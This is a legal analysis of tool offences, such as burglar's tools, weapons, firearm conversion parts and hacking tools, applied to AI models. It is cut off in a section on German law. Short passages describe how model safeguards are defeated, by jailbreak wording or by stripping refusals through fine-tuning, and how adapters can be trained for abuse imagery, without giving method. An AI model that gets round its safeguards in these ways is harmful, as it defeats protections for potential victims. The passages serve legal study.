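# Tool Offences and AI Models: Criminalising Possession and Supply Rather Than Harmful Acts

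## What a tool offence is and how it differs from an offence of doing harm

Most serious crimes are act offences, which consist of doing or causing harm, such as killing, stealing or breaking into a house. A tool offence is the crime of making, possessing or supplying something that someone could use to do harm. It is complete as soon as the person does any of these, even if nobody ever uses the thing to do harm.

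The difference is easiest to see when both offences concern the same harm. Suppose a man in England uses an AI image program to create a sexual image of a child. Creating the image is an act offence. His neighbour keeps on a hard drive a program that somebody has adapted to create such images, but never runs it. Although the neighbour has created no image, keeping the program is a tool offence under section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which was not yet in force in late July 2026.

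Legal philosophers have drawn much the same distinction in different terms. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), calls an offence consummate if the conduct it forbids causes harm every time, as theft does. An offence is nonconsummate if the conduct need not cause harm every time, though it usually raises the risk of harm. Possession of burglar's tools is one of Husak's examples. Lawyers more often use the word inchoate, meaning begun but unfinished. Dubber, in *Policing Possession* (2001), a study of American possession crimes, defines an inchoate crime as one "that inflicts no harm" and counts possession as inchoate.

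The boundaries between these classes of offence are not sharp. In 2009 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought it "a hopeless task" to search the criminal law for every offence that is inchoate in substance but not in name. Examining the elements of an offence is more useful than arguing over its label.

### The four parts of a tool offence

Every tool offence concerns a thing. A statute may name a class of objects, as the Explosive Substances Act 1883 does, or it may describe a thing by its history, with the phrase "made or adapted" for some criminal use. Read literally, that phrase covers a thing because of what somebody made or altered it to do, not merely because a criminal might find it useful. The thing need not be a physical object, since the 2026 Act extends to programs, electronic information and services.

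The conduct in a tool offence may be making, possessing, supplying or using the tool. Possession requires the least of the accused. It is a state that can last for years while the possessor does nothing, which is why Dubber calls it a "nonact". Supply involves another person, so it also raises the separate matter of complicity, meaning liability for helping or encouraging a crime that someone else commits. Using the tool to do harm is normally an act offence already, so tool offences concentrate on earlier conduct.

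The mental element is what the accused must intend, know, believe or suspect, and each of these verbs sets a different requirement. *Inchoate offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance to prosecutors on encouraging and assisting crime, treats belief as more than suspicion, and does not count a suspicious person who shuts his eyes to the circumstances as believing. A crime of possessing a thing with intent to endanger life therefore covers far fewer people, and is much harder to prove, than a crime of possessing it with cause to suspect what it is.

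Finally, tool offences vary in their defences and in who has to prove them. Ordinarily the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Under a reverse burden, the accused must prove the defence, usually by showing that it is more likely than not to be true. Drafters can choose which side has to prove a given fact. One statute may require the prosecution to prove that the accused knew what a file was, while another may require the accused to prove that he did not know. A jury that cannot tell whether he knew must therefore acquit under the first statute but convict under the second.

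The Law Commission defended a reverse burden, which would require people accused of encouraging a crime or conspiring to commit one to prove that they acted reasonably. It reasoned that the prosecution would still have to prove the offence, and that the accused is likely to know best why he acted. It also accepted that the further an act is from actual harm, the stronger the case for allowing a defence based on motive. Possessing a tool may be very far from actual harm, so on that principle the defences to a tool offence deserve as much attention as the prohibition.

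The four parts compensate for one another. Nearly every home has a kitchen knife, so a statute that covers kitchen knives must rely on a demanding mental element, on where the person carries the knife, or on generous defences. Legislators can set a less demanding mental element for things that hardly anyone has an honest use for.

### Attempt and mere preparation

English law has tool offences as well as the crime of attempt, which covers people who set out to commit an offence and do not finish. *Inchoate offences* (2023), an encyclopedia chapter, separates general inchoate offences from bespoke ones. Attempt is general because it applies to nearly every serious crime, while a tool offence is bespoke because legislators write it for a particular kind of thing.

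Under section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of attempting an offence if they intend to commit it and do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The American writer Joshua Dressler, whom Husak quotes, divides an intentional crime into six stages: having the idea, weighing it, settling on it, preparing, beginning and finishing. His example of preparing is obtaining the means to commit the crime. In English law, an attempt starts at about the point where the defendant moves from preparing to beginning or, in the phrase judges have used since 1990, "embarks upon the crime proper".

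*R v Gary William Geddes* (1996) shows how much a person can prepare without committing an attempt. Geddes entered a school carrying rope, masking tape and a big kitchen knife in his rucksack, and the evidence suggested that he had waited in a lavatory cubicle. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal accepted that his intention was clear but quashed the conviction because he had not spoken to, approached or confronted any pupil. The test the CPS draws from the case is whether a defendant had actually tried to commit the crime or had only got ready, or "equipped himself", to do so. Possessing the tools for a crime is close to the standard example of only getting ready.

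*Geddes* has critics, and it may mark the furthest a person can go without committing an attempt. Northern Ireland has an attempt provision in the same words, and in July 2025 the Crown Court in Northern Ireland, in *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire* (2025), grouped the case with others that appear narrow and are arguably inconsistent with recent decisions. Distance from the scene is also no longer a reliable guide to whether there was an attempt. In *Regina v Campbell (Tony)* (1991), about a planned robbery of a post office, the court thought an attempt extremely unlikely where the would-be robber had not reached the place. Thirty years later the Court of Appeal accepted that a parent might embark on an attempted child abduction a considerable way from the port. But these qualifications concern people who had started to carry out a plan, and none makes mere ownership of the equipment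 an attempt.

Prosecutors often charge a tool offence alongside an offence of doing harm, and the case of Michael Stone shows how the two differ. In November 2006 Stone walked into the parliament building at Stormont with home-made bombs, knives, an axe, a garrotte and an imitation gun, intending to kill two politicians. He lit the fuse of a bomb in the entrance hall before the guards overpowered him. In *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011), the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland upheld his convictions for attempted murder because lighting the fuse was part of carrying out the plan. The judges expressed no view on whether anything he did before that would have been enough. That question did not arise for the charges of possessing explosives with intent to endanger life, or for those concerning the knives and the imitation gun, because Stone had already committed those offences before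 he lit the fuse.

The same gap matters in the case of Farrell and Maguire, whom prosecutors accused of helping a third man plant a bomb under a police officer's car. The bomb lay on the ground, and the defence argued that somebody still had to attach it, test it, set the timer and arm it, so everything before that was preparation. Even if that argument defeats the charge of attempted murder, it does not affect the charge of possessing explosives with intent, which does not depend on how many steps remained.

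Under this test, the neighbour with the adapted program has only equipped himself. If he has no settled plan to create an image, he also lacks the intention that every attempt requires. An attempt would probably begin only when he ran the program with a request for such an image, and seconds later the image would exist and he would have committed the full offence. Police may have minutes or hours to intervene after someone plants a bomb under a car, but they would have almost no time to stop an image being generated. Legislators who want the police to act before the harm therefore need an offence that covers preparation. Someone who adapts a program for other people to use is even further from an attempt, since he may never mean to create an image himself.

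### What an AI model is

The program on the neighbour's hard drive is an AI model. Its behaviour depends mostly on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. Training means running the model on many examples, such as pictures with captions, and adjusting the weights little by little until the output is close to what the developer wants. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model. Developers make many models for general use, so the same image model can draw a teapot or a street in Lisbon.

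Control over a model depends largely on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and people reach it over the internet, so the provider can monitor their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that the developer cannot recall one after release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability.

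People can also change a model after its developer has finished with it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does or does well. Most fine-tuning is ordinary, such as a furniture company teaching an image model what its chairs look like. The person who does it may save a complete new set of weights or only an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small file of extra weights that does nothing alone but changes a base model when someone loads the two together. If somebody trains an adapter for a criminal purpose, the adapter and the base model that provides most of the ability may come from different people and sit on different computers, which makes it awkward to apply a law written for a single criminal object.

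Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from producing prohibited output. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are filters, which are separate programs that check inputs and outputs, and the provider of a hosted model may also monitor its customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage, though in tests skilled attackers still got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. The combination is strongest on a hosted model, because someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the provider's monitoring, and does not have to run a filter.

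"Removing" safeguards can mean two things that the law may need to distinguish. A user may find wording that gets an answer the model should have refused, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Or somebody may alter a copy of the model so that it no longer has the refusals or filters its developer built in. The result is a safeguard-stripped model that people can keep, copy and pass on, which is the sort of object a tool offence can readily describe. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reported thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

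Removing a model's refusals does not tailor it to any particular crime. A novelist who writes about murder may want such a model because the original kept refusing to help with the plot, and a security researcher may want one for similar reasons. When someone fine-tunes a model on images of child abuse, however, the alteration itself is good evidence of the intended use.

Older tool offences mostly concern objects with few uses. A jemmy, the short crowbar associated with burglars, opens doors and crates. A general-purpose model does thousands of lawful things and, given the wrong request or adapter, a few gravely criminal ones. Capability alone is a poor test of whether it should be a crime to make, keep or supply a model, because it would cover many ordinary image models as well as those that people have adapted for abuse. A better test might be the alteration someone made, that person's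 purpose, or the state of mind of whoever has the file now. These tests can give different results, because a researcher who tests filters, a hobbyist who downloaded a bundle of models without looking inside, and a man who means to create abuse images may all have exactly the same weights.

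## Burglary tools, offensive weapons and firearms

English law identifies criminal tools in three main ways. Some offences apply to any object if the person who has it intends it for use in a crime. Others depend on what the object was made or altered to do. A few ban a whole class of objects, whatever the owner intends to do with them.

### Any object carried for a crime

Section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, headed *Going equipped for stealing, etc*, is the modern law on burglar's tools. A person commits the offence by having an article with him, away from home, for use in a burglary or theft or in connection with one. The maximum sentence is three years. The article may be a jemmy or an ordinary object such as a pair of gloves or an empty holdall, so liability depends almost entirely on why he has it.

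The leading case on that purpose is *Regina v Ellames* (1974). The prosecution accused Ellames of possessing equipment from an armed robbery earlier the same day, and the trial judge thought this past use was enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the accused must intend the article to be used in a future burglary or theft. A general intention is enough, so the prosecution need not identify a particular theft, and the accused need not intend to use the article himself. For example, a man who carries a crowbar for a burglar to use is guilty even if the burglar has not yet chosen a house.

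An article can be too remotely connected with a theft to count. *Theft Act Offences*, the CPS guidance, gives the example of a man who had somebody else's driving licence and meant to use it to get a job with a company he planned to steal from. The maker's purpose matters only as evidence. If somebody made or adapted the article for burglary or theft, a jury may infer that the accused had it for that use, though a locksmith with a set of picks can rebut the inference.

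Parliament extended this model to software in the Fraud Act 2006. Section 6 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or control any article for use in fraud. There is no exception for things kept at home. Under section 8, an article "includes any program or data held in electronic form". The Act's explanatory notes mention programs that generate credit card numbers, templates for blank utility bills, and files listing other people's card details.

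The courts have applied the rule in *Ellames* to fraud. In *R v Sakalouskas* (2013), a man had opened bank accounts with false identity documents and used the debit cards to obtain £1,471 worth of fuel. More than nine months after he opened the second account, police found a 25-litre can in his car boot. The trial judge allowed the jury to convict him of possessing the can based on its past use. The Court of Appeal quashed that conviction, reasoning that otherwise an innocent person who knowingly kept something another person had used for fraud would be a criminal. However, the intended use need not help to commit the fraud. In *Regina v Smith (Andrew)* (2020), the court held that section 6 can cover a document created after a fraud to hide it.

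Section 7 of the Fraud Act applies to people who make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article. The prosecution must prove either that the accused intended the article to be used for fraud or that he knew it was designed or adapted for fraud. A programmer who sells a card-number generator, knowing it was designed for fraud, is therefore guilty even if he does not care what his customers do with it. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as for fraud itself.

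For the possession offences, a small change to the object makes no legal difference. Even the ordinary petrol can would have been enough for an offence if the person possessing it had the required intention. Possessing a heavily altered object is not an offence if the person has no criminal purpose. Alteration does matter under section 7, because a supplier who knows about it can be guilty.

### Weapons made, adapted or intended for injury

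Section 1 of the Prevention of Crime Act 1953 prohibits having an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or reasonable excuse. An offensive weapon is an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or one that the carrier intends for such use. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Offensive weapons*, a chapter of their criminal law textbook, explain how much depends on which description applies.

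Suppose the police stop three people on a high street. A woman has a flick knife, a teenager has a screwdriver he has ground to a spike for fighting, and a man has a kitchen knife.

The courts treat it as settled that a flick knife is a weapon because it is made for use as one. The prosecution has to prove only that the defendant had it with her in public. She is then guilty unless she proves, on the balance of probabilities, that she had a reasonable excuse. It would not help her if the knife doubled as a cigarette lighter, an argument the Court of Appeal rejected in 2011. An honest mistake is not an excuse in itself either, so a man who mistook an extendable baton for an aerial had no defence on that ground.

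The teenager's screwdriver was made as an ordinary tool, but grinding it has put it in the same legal position as the flick knife. The prosecution does not have to prove that he meant to stab anyone that day, although a jury would have to agree that the screwdriver had been adapted to cause injury.

The kitchen knife was not made or adapted to injure people, so the prosecution must prove that the man was carrying it intending to injure someone. Recklessness is not enough, nor normally is an intention only to frighten. An intention to use the knife if the occasion arises is enough.

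That would leave a gap for knives, since many people who carry one will deny any such intention. Parliament filled it with section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, which covers almost any blade or sharp point in public except a small folding pocket knife. The man with the kitchen knife is guilty under that section, whatever he intends, unless he proves a good reason, such as taking it to work. Section 139 does not cover an ordinary screwdriver. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of possessing a knife with intent to cause unlawful violence. According to *Biggest shake up in decades to tackle local crime*, a government announcement, this offence will carry up to seven years, against four years under the 1953 and 1988 Acts. The offence and sentence for carrying the same knife can therefore depend on what intent the prosecution can prove.

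Ormerod and Laird think "adapted" in the 1953 Act probably means altered so as to become suitable for causing injury, but they regard it as uncertain whether the intention of the person who made the alteration matters. In their view, a bottle broken by accident is not adapted, even though it has become a better weapon. They also doubt a decision that unscrewing a pool cue to use the butt end might amount to adapting it. If intention matters, the prosecution may have to prove the purpose of someone who altered the article long before the accused got it, but if it doesn't, an accident can create a prohibited weapon. The uncertainty would be greater for a computer file that several people had each changed a little.

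The courts have been careful not to use the carrying offence to punish an assault twice. *R v Kalinga* (2026) arose from an early-morning fight in Bournemouth. A passer-by handed Kalinga his opponent's crutch, and he hit the man with it within a second or two. The jury convicted him of assault and of having an offensive weapon, but the Court of Appeal quashed the weapon conviction. It said that when an object is not inherently a weapon, picking it up with the intention of using it must be distinct from the assault itself. This rule dates from 1975, when a carpenter who pulled a hammer from his case and struck a man at Blackfriars station was held not guilty of the weapon offence. But a man who walked 30 metres with a cricket bat to join a street fight had already committed the offence by the time he arrived.

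The reasoning in the carpenter's case applies to tool offences generally. The criminal law before 1953 could deal with people who used weapons, but it had no way to stop people carrying them beforehand. Parliament passed the 1953 Act to fill that gap. If every armed assault were also a weapon offence, the extra charge would only complicate the trial.

### Prohibited firearms

Section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 bans possessing listed weapons without official authority. These include machine guns, most handguns, and devices that discharge a noxious liquid, gas "or other thing". The possessor's purpose is irrelevant to guilt. His knowledge is mostly irrelevant too, as the Court of Appeal decided in *R v Deyemi* (2007). Two men had a stun gun, which counts as a prohibited weapon because it discharges electricity, and they said they had mistaken it for a torch. The court held that the prosecution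 had to prove only that they knowingly had the object and that it was in fact a prohibited weapon. This is strict liability, which means the accused can be guilty without knowing the fact that makes the conduct criminal.

Some weapons other than firearms are also prohibited. The Crown Prosecution Service guidance on knives and offensive weapons describes a separate offence of having certain listed weapons even in private, subject to several defences. Flick knives have their own statute, and possessing one at home has been an offence since 2021. The woman on the high street would therefore have been breaking the law before she left the house, unlike the man with the kitchen knife.

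The US Supreme Court took a different view of ignorance in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle that civilians could lawfully own. Somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from the military M-16, so that the rifle could fire repeatedly with one pull of the trigger. That made it a machine gun under federal law, and possessing one unregistered carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that his ignorance was no defence if he knew he had a dangerous device of a kind that might well be regulated.

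By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove the owner knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. The statute did not mention knowledge, but courts ordinarily presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, stressed that millions of Americans own guns lawfully, so owning one does not by itself alert a person that something may be wrong. The Court distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades, which hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own. Convictions remained possible because a jury can infer knowledge from the weapon's appearance or from how its owner used it.

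The two approaches differ most when someone has altered an ordinary object in a way the next owner cannot see. An unsuspecting owner of an altered rifle would be guilty under the reasoning in *Deyemi* but not under *Staples*. This problem is acute for altered AI models, because a file's name and size do not reveal what the model was trained to do. Under strict liability, even people who had copied a file without testing it would be guilty. The American rule is fairer to them, but it requires the prosecution to prove what each person knew.

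### Conversion parts and unfinished kits

Firearms law also covers things that are not yet weapons. The American definition of a machine gun includes some of the parts that convert other guns into one. A "switch", for instance, is a small device that fits on the back of a pistol and makes it fire continuously. Someone who owns a switch but no pistol possesses a machine gun in law, even though the switch cannot fire anything by itself.

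Congress kept this rule fairly narrow. A single part counts as a machine gun only if it is "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one. A combination of parts counts if it was designed and intended for that use, or if one person has all the parts needed to assemble a machine gun. An ordinary spring or trigger does not count just because a skilled person could use it in a conversion. An adapter trained to make a general image model produce abuse images is comparable to a conversion part because it also does nothing on its own.

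A part must also produce exactly the result that the statute describes. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court considered bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to help a shooter fire very rapidly. It held 6–3 that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger still has to be released and engaged again for every shot. A precise definition of a prohibited class gives fair warning, but it also lets people sell devices that fall outside it and have nearly the same effect.

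*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned gun kits that buyers finish at home, known as ghost guns because they had no serial numbers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and a weapon's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule applying that definition to some kits and some unfinished frames and receivers. Manufacturers and gun owners argued that the agency lacked the power to do this because a box of parts is not a weapon.

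The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven to two. Justice Gorsuch observed that people often name an unfinished object after what it is meant to become, as when an author calls a draft a novel. One of the kits before the Court contained all the components of a pistol, and a person who had never seen the kit before assembled a working gun in 21 minutes using common tools and online videos. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid in every application, so the Court needed to find only that some products clearly qualified. It left open how much unfinished work would take a product outside the Act. The main consequence was that sellers of qualifying kits needed licences, serial numbers and background checks on their customers, which is milder than a ban.

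Britain's Firearms Act 1982 uses a similar test. It extends many of the controls on real guns to imitation firearms that are readily convertible, meaning that the conversion needs no special skill and no tools beyond those people commonly use for building and maintenance work at home. Unlike the men in *Deyemi*, an owner has a defence if he can show that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the imitation was convertible.

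These rules offer three ways to legislate for an object that becomes dangerous after a small change. A statute can cover the altered object, as with the sharpened screwdriver; the component that alters it, as with the switch; or the unfinished object, if finishing it takes little time, skill or equipment. The third option is risky for general-purpose objects. Gorsuch relied on the gun kit being meant to become a gun, as well as on the 21 minutes it took to assemble, whereas an ordinary image model is not meant to become a tool for abuse, even if it is easy to alter.

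### Recent offences in the United Kingdom

Three new sets of offences combine these techniques. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 includes offences concerning articles for use in serious crime. According to the Home Office's impact assessment of the *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill 2025* (2025), they cover possessing, importing, making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply anything on a list. The list includes pill presses, hidden compartments in vehicles, and templates for 3D-printed firearms, and the Home Secretary can amend it. A template is only a file of instructions for printing a gun or gun part, so listing it takes firearms control a step further back from the finished weapon than the American law on kits does. It also shows that Parliament is willing to treat data as a dangerous article outside fraud.

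For these offences, the prosecution must show that the accused had or dealt with the article in circumstances giving rise to a reasonable suspicion that someone would use it in connection with a serious offence. The accused can then escape conviction by proving that he neither intended nor suspected such a use. Under the Theft Act, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove the criminal purpose. The 2025 Act became law on 2 December 2025, although Royal Assent does not by itself bring every offence in an Act into force.

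The vehicle-theft device offences in section 149 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 follow the same pattern. They concern electronic devices such as those thieves use to copy or relay the signal from a keyless car's fob. The *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) factsheet lists possession, importation, making, adapting and supplying among the prohibited conduct. The magazine Auto Express reported that the accused must prove they neither intended nor suspected that the device would be used in vehicle theft. The offence of going equipped already covered a thief caught in the street with such a device, if the prosecution could prove an intention to steal. The new law also covers devices kept at home and does not require the prosecution to prove that intention.

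SIM farms are devices that hold many mobile phone SIM cards, and fraudsters use them to send scam texts in bulk. The same Act bans supplying or possessing one. *Measures Impacting on Business*, a Home Office assessment, describes exceptions for people with a good reason and for suppliers who have carried out adequate checks, and gives the maximum penalty in England and Wales as an unlimited fine. The prosecution does not have to prove intent to commit fraud. SIM farms are close to a prohibited class, but the penalty is much lighter than under section 5 of the Firearms Act and there is an exception for legitimate business users.

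Neither ban took effect automatically when the Crime and Policing Act 2026 was passed, because under section 255 most of the Act starts only when ministers make regulations. After the Act became law, the law firm DWF listed SIM farms and vehicle-theft devices among the measures not yet in force. The Home Office published its guidance, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), on 27 July.

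## Hacking tools and the problem of lawful uses

The SIM farm ban has an exception for businesses that use the devices honestly. Hacking tools are harder to legislate for, because people who defend computer systems need many of the same programs as people who break into them. A network scanner, for example, sends messages to a range of internet addresses and lists the machines that answer, the services they offer and often the version of the software they run. An administrator can use the list to find servers that need updating, and a hacker can use it to choose a target.

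### The offences in section 3A

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is Britain's main law against hacking. Its act offences include seeking unauthorised access to a program or data (section 1), impairing a computer, for instance by flooding a website with traffic (section 3), and causing or risking serious damage (section 3ZA). Parliament added tool offences in 2006, as section 3A. In the current text, published on the government's legislation website as *Computer misuse offences*, an "article" includes programs and data, as in the Fraud Act. The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years, compared with ten for supplying articles for fraud.

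A person commits the intent offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply any article, intending someone to use it to commit one of those crimes or to help commit it. A man who writes an ordinary scanner so that a friend can break into a hospital's network is guilty, but a developer with no such intention does not commit this offence, however dangerous the program.

The belief offence applies to anyone who supplies or offers an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in one of the crimes, even if they do not want it to be used that way. A programmer who writes a program but never supplies or offers it does not commit this offence.

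A person commits the obtaining offence by getting an article intending to use it for one of the crimes, or with a view to its being supplied for such use. The original wording, in *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, covered only people who meant the article to be passed on. Parliament extended the offence in 2015 to people who intend to use the article themselves. The intention must exist when the person gets the article. Someone who downloads a scanner for work and decides a year later to hack with it has not committed the offence, and section 3A has no possession offence that would cover them.

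### Why the word "likely" alarmed researchers

Honest developers worry most about the belief offence, because good intentions do not excuse it and section 3A has no defence for research, testing or reasonable excuse. The security company Rapid7 (2021) called it one of the most concerning parts of the Act because it endangers open-source testing tools and proof-of-concept code, meaning short programs that show a security flaw is real by exploiting it. Researchers publish such code so that others can check the flaw and test their repairs, but criminals can read it too.

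Suppose a developer posts a free scanner online, 100,000 people download it, and one in a thousand uses it for hacking. The developer can be practically certain that somebody will commit a crime with it, since about a hundred people will. Yet the chance that any particular copy will be misused is only 0.1%. The Act does not define "likely" or specify which of these probabilities matters. It is more natural to use the probability for each copy, because the offence concerns the article that the accused supplied. If the probability that anybody will misuse the program were used instead, publishing almost any popular security tool would be a crime.

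The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance is meant to reassure researchers. Prosecutors must prove that the suspect believed the article was likely to be used in an offence, and suspicion is not enough. In judging what was likely, they should consider what the article can do and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts a program circulated to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with one posted openly. Prosecutors should also consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes, has a large installed base and is sold through legitimate channels, and how its use in the offence compares with its original purpose.

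These questions make sense for an established commercial product but suit free software badly. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, objected that the commercial-sale test in the first version of the guidance ignored how much software is free, the Computer Crime Research Center reported. A newly published tool has no installed base, and most open-source developers post their work openly. The guidance also tells prosecutors to consider whether someone developed the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence, which combines two different standards, since a program developed primarily for crime may also have a lawful purpose.

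Guidance also cannot change the offence. It affects who is charged, but a court trying the case must apply the Act. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Act, made a similar complaint about a later revision of the guidance in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020).

### Who prosecutors have charged

The defendants in the reported cases are very different from the honest developer. Adam Mudd was 16 when he began selling access to the Titanium Stresser, a program he had written to launch distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with bogus requests. The word "stresser" suggests a service for testing how much traffic one's own website can handle. According to *Regina v Adam Lewis Christopher Mudd* (2017), the program had 112,298 registered users, who made more than 1.7 million attacks on some 666,000 internet addresses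 and domain names. Mudd made 593 attacks himself, including one on his own college. A games company lost about £184,000 in revenue.

Mudd pleaded guilty to impairing computers, money laundering and a tool offence under section 3A. The judge gave him 24 months' detention for each of the first two crimes and nine months for the tool offence, to be served concurrently, so the tool offence did not lengthen his detention. The Court of Appeal reduced the total to 21 months because he deserved more credit for his guilty plea. The sentencing judge treated enabling attacks as the program's sole purpose, so lawful use was not a difficulty in the case.

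Tool offences were more central to the case against Goncalo Esteves of Colchester. From 2011 to 2015 he ran reFUD.me, a website where customers could check whether antivirus software would detect their malware, without the antivirus companies finding out. He also sold Cryptex, which scrambled malware so that it would escape detection. Enterprise Times' *KillaMuvz jailed for 24 months* (2018) lists two section 3A charges and one of money laundering. Esteves had claimed his business was legitimate, but he pleaded guilty, and the court jailed him for two years.

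The evidence of what Esteves knew was strong. The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* (2018) describes a customer who wanted to put a remote-access program on his former girlfriend's computer to see what she was doing. Esteves suggested that he do something nice for her instead, then sold him the program anyway. This is close to a textbook example of the belief offence, because Esteves knew how the customer would use the program, even though he would have preferred a different use. Because Esteves pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide whether someone who runs a checking service on his own website is "supplying an article". The answer would matter for a hosted AI model, which customers also use without receiving a copy.

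An article can consist entirely of data. After the 2015 attack on the telephone company TalkTalk, Connor Allsopp gave a hacker named Matthew Hanley files that included about 492,000 email addresses with passwords. Allsopp was convicted of supplying the files, although they proved nearly worthless. In *Regina v Connor Douglas Allsopp* (2019), the Court of Appeal upheld his seven-month sentence for that offence, concurrent with eight months for supplying stolen customer records for use in fraud. Hanley pleaded guilty to obtaining the same files, so both the supplier and the recipient committed a tool offence.

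Prosecutions under the Act are rare. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) counted 422 in a decade, and ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* gives 57 for that year, compared with 17,600 reported cases of hacking. Both totals cover the whole Act, so only some of these prosecutions can have been under section 3A. Dorset Police recorded six offences of making, adapting or supplying articles between January 2019 and November 2025, which may not have led to charges.

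Charging practice partly explains the low numbers. The Crown Prosecution Service said in a freedom-of-information reply that when computer misuse forms part of another crime, such as blackmail, it normally prosecutes only the other crime. Its guidance also points prosecutors to the Fraud Act, which carries heavier sentences. The low numbers therefore do not prove that few people supply hacking tools. They also do not prove that the law does not deter researchers, because a developer who decides not to publish a tool never appears in the statistics.

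### Reform in 2026

Campaigners have sought a statutory defence for security research since 2020. Ministers were still resisting in January 2025, when the science minister, Patrick Vallance, warned of a loophole for criminals. The government changed its position that December, and in May 2026 the King's Speech promised reform through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. In July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the bill as forthcoming.

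The defence that ministers had in mind was narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who said the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems by British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people held that accreditation, in an industry of nearly 70,000. Accredited researchers would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real. The Home Office replied that it would keep refining the proposal with the industry.

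On that account, the defence would protect some people who run a scanner, but not anyone for writing or publishing one. It would apply only to unauthorised access, which is a separate offence from supplying tools, so the supply offence based on the supplier's belief would remain unchanged.

The government also plans Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let a court restrict what a suspected hacker may do, with criminal penalties for a breach. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency argued for them in July 2026, after two young men each received five and a half years for hacking Transport for London. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Like a tool offence, such an order lets the police act before an attack, but it creates no risk for others who use the same software because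 it controls only one dangerous person.

### The international conventions

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, the first international treaty on cybercrime, uses a different test. Article 6 requires member states to criminalise producing, selling, procuring or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the accused intends someone to use it for such an offence. States must also criminalise possessing such a tool with the same intent, unless they have made a reservation.

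According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only devices made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a device had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every device that a criminal might use. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. This test does not apply to passwords and access codes, since nearly all of them exist for lawful use. Liability for those depends on the accused's intent. This part of the article covers items like Allsopp's list of email addresses and passwords.

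Article 6 also has an exclusion under which states are not to read it as imposing liability on someone who makes or has a tool for a purpose other than crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The exclusion is logically unnecessary, because a tester has no criminal intent, but it is useful in practice because a company's lawyer can cite it. Section 3A has no equivalent.

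The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, repeats this scheme almost word for word in article 11. It adds "obtaining" to the list of prohibited conduct and extends the provision on passwords to electronic signatures. It keeps the word "primarily", the requirement of intent and the exclusion for authorised testing.

The British belief offence goes further than either treaty requires. A supplier can commit it without intending any crime, even if the program was not designed for crime. The treaties set a minimum, so Britain is free to do this.

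### The German rule on purpose

Germany implemented the Budapest Convention in 2007 with section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section makes it an offence to prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing passwords or "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an act". The maximum sentence was one year and is now two. The section omits the word "primarily" and has no exclusion for testing, and security researchers reacted much as they had in Britain. Michael Rossberg, who developed a wireless network scanner called KisMAC, stopped work on it that summer and blamed the new law.

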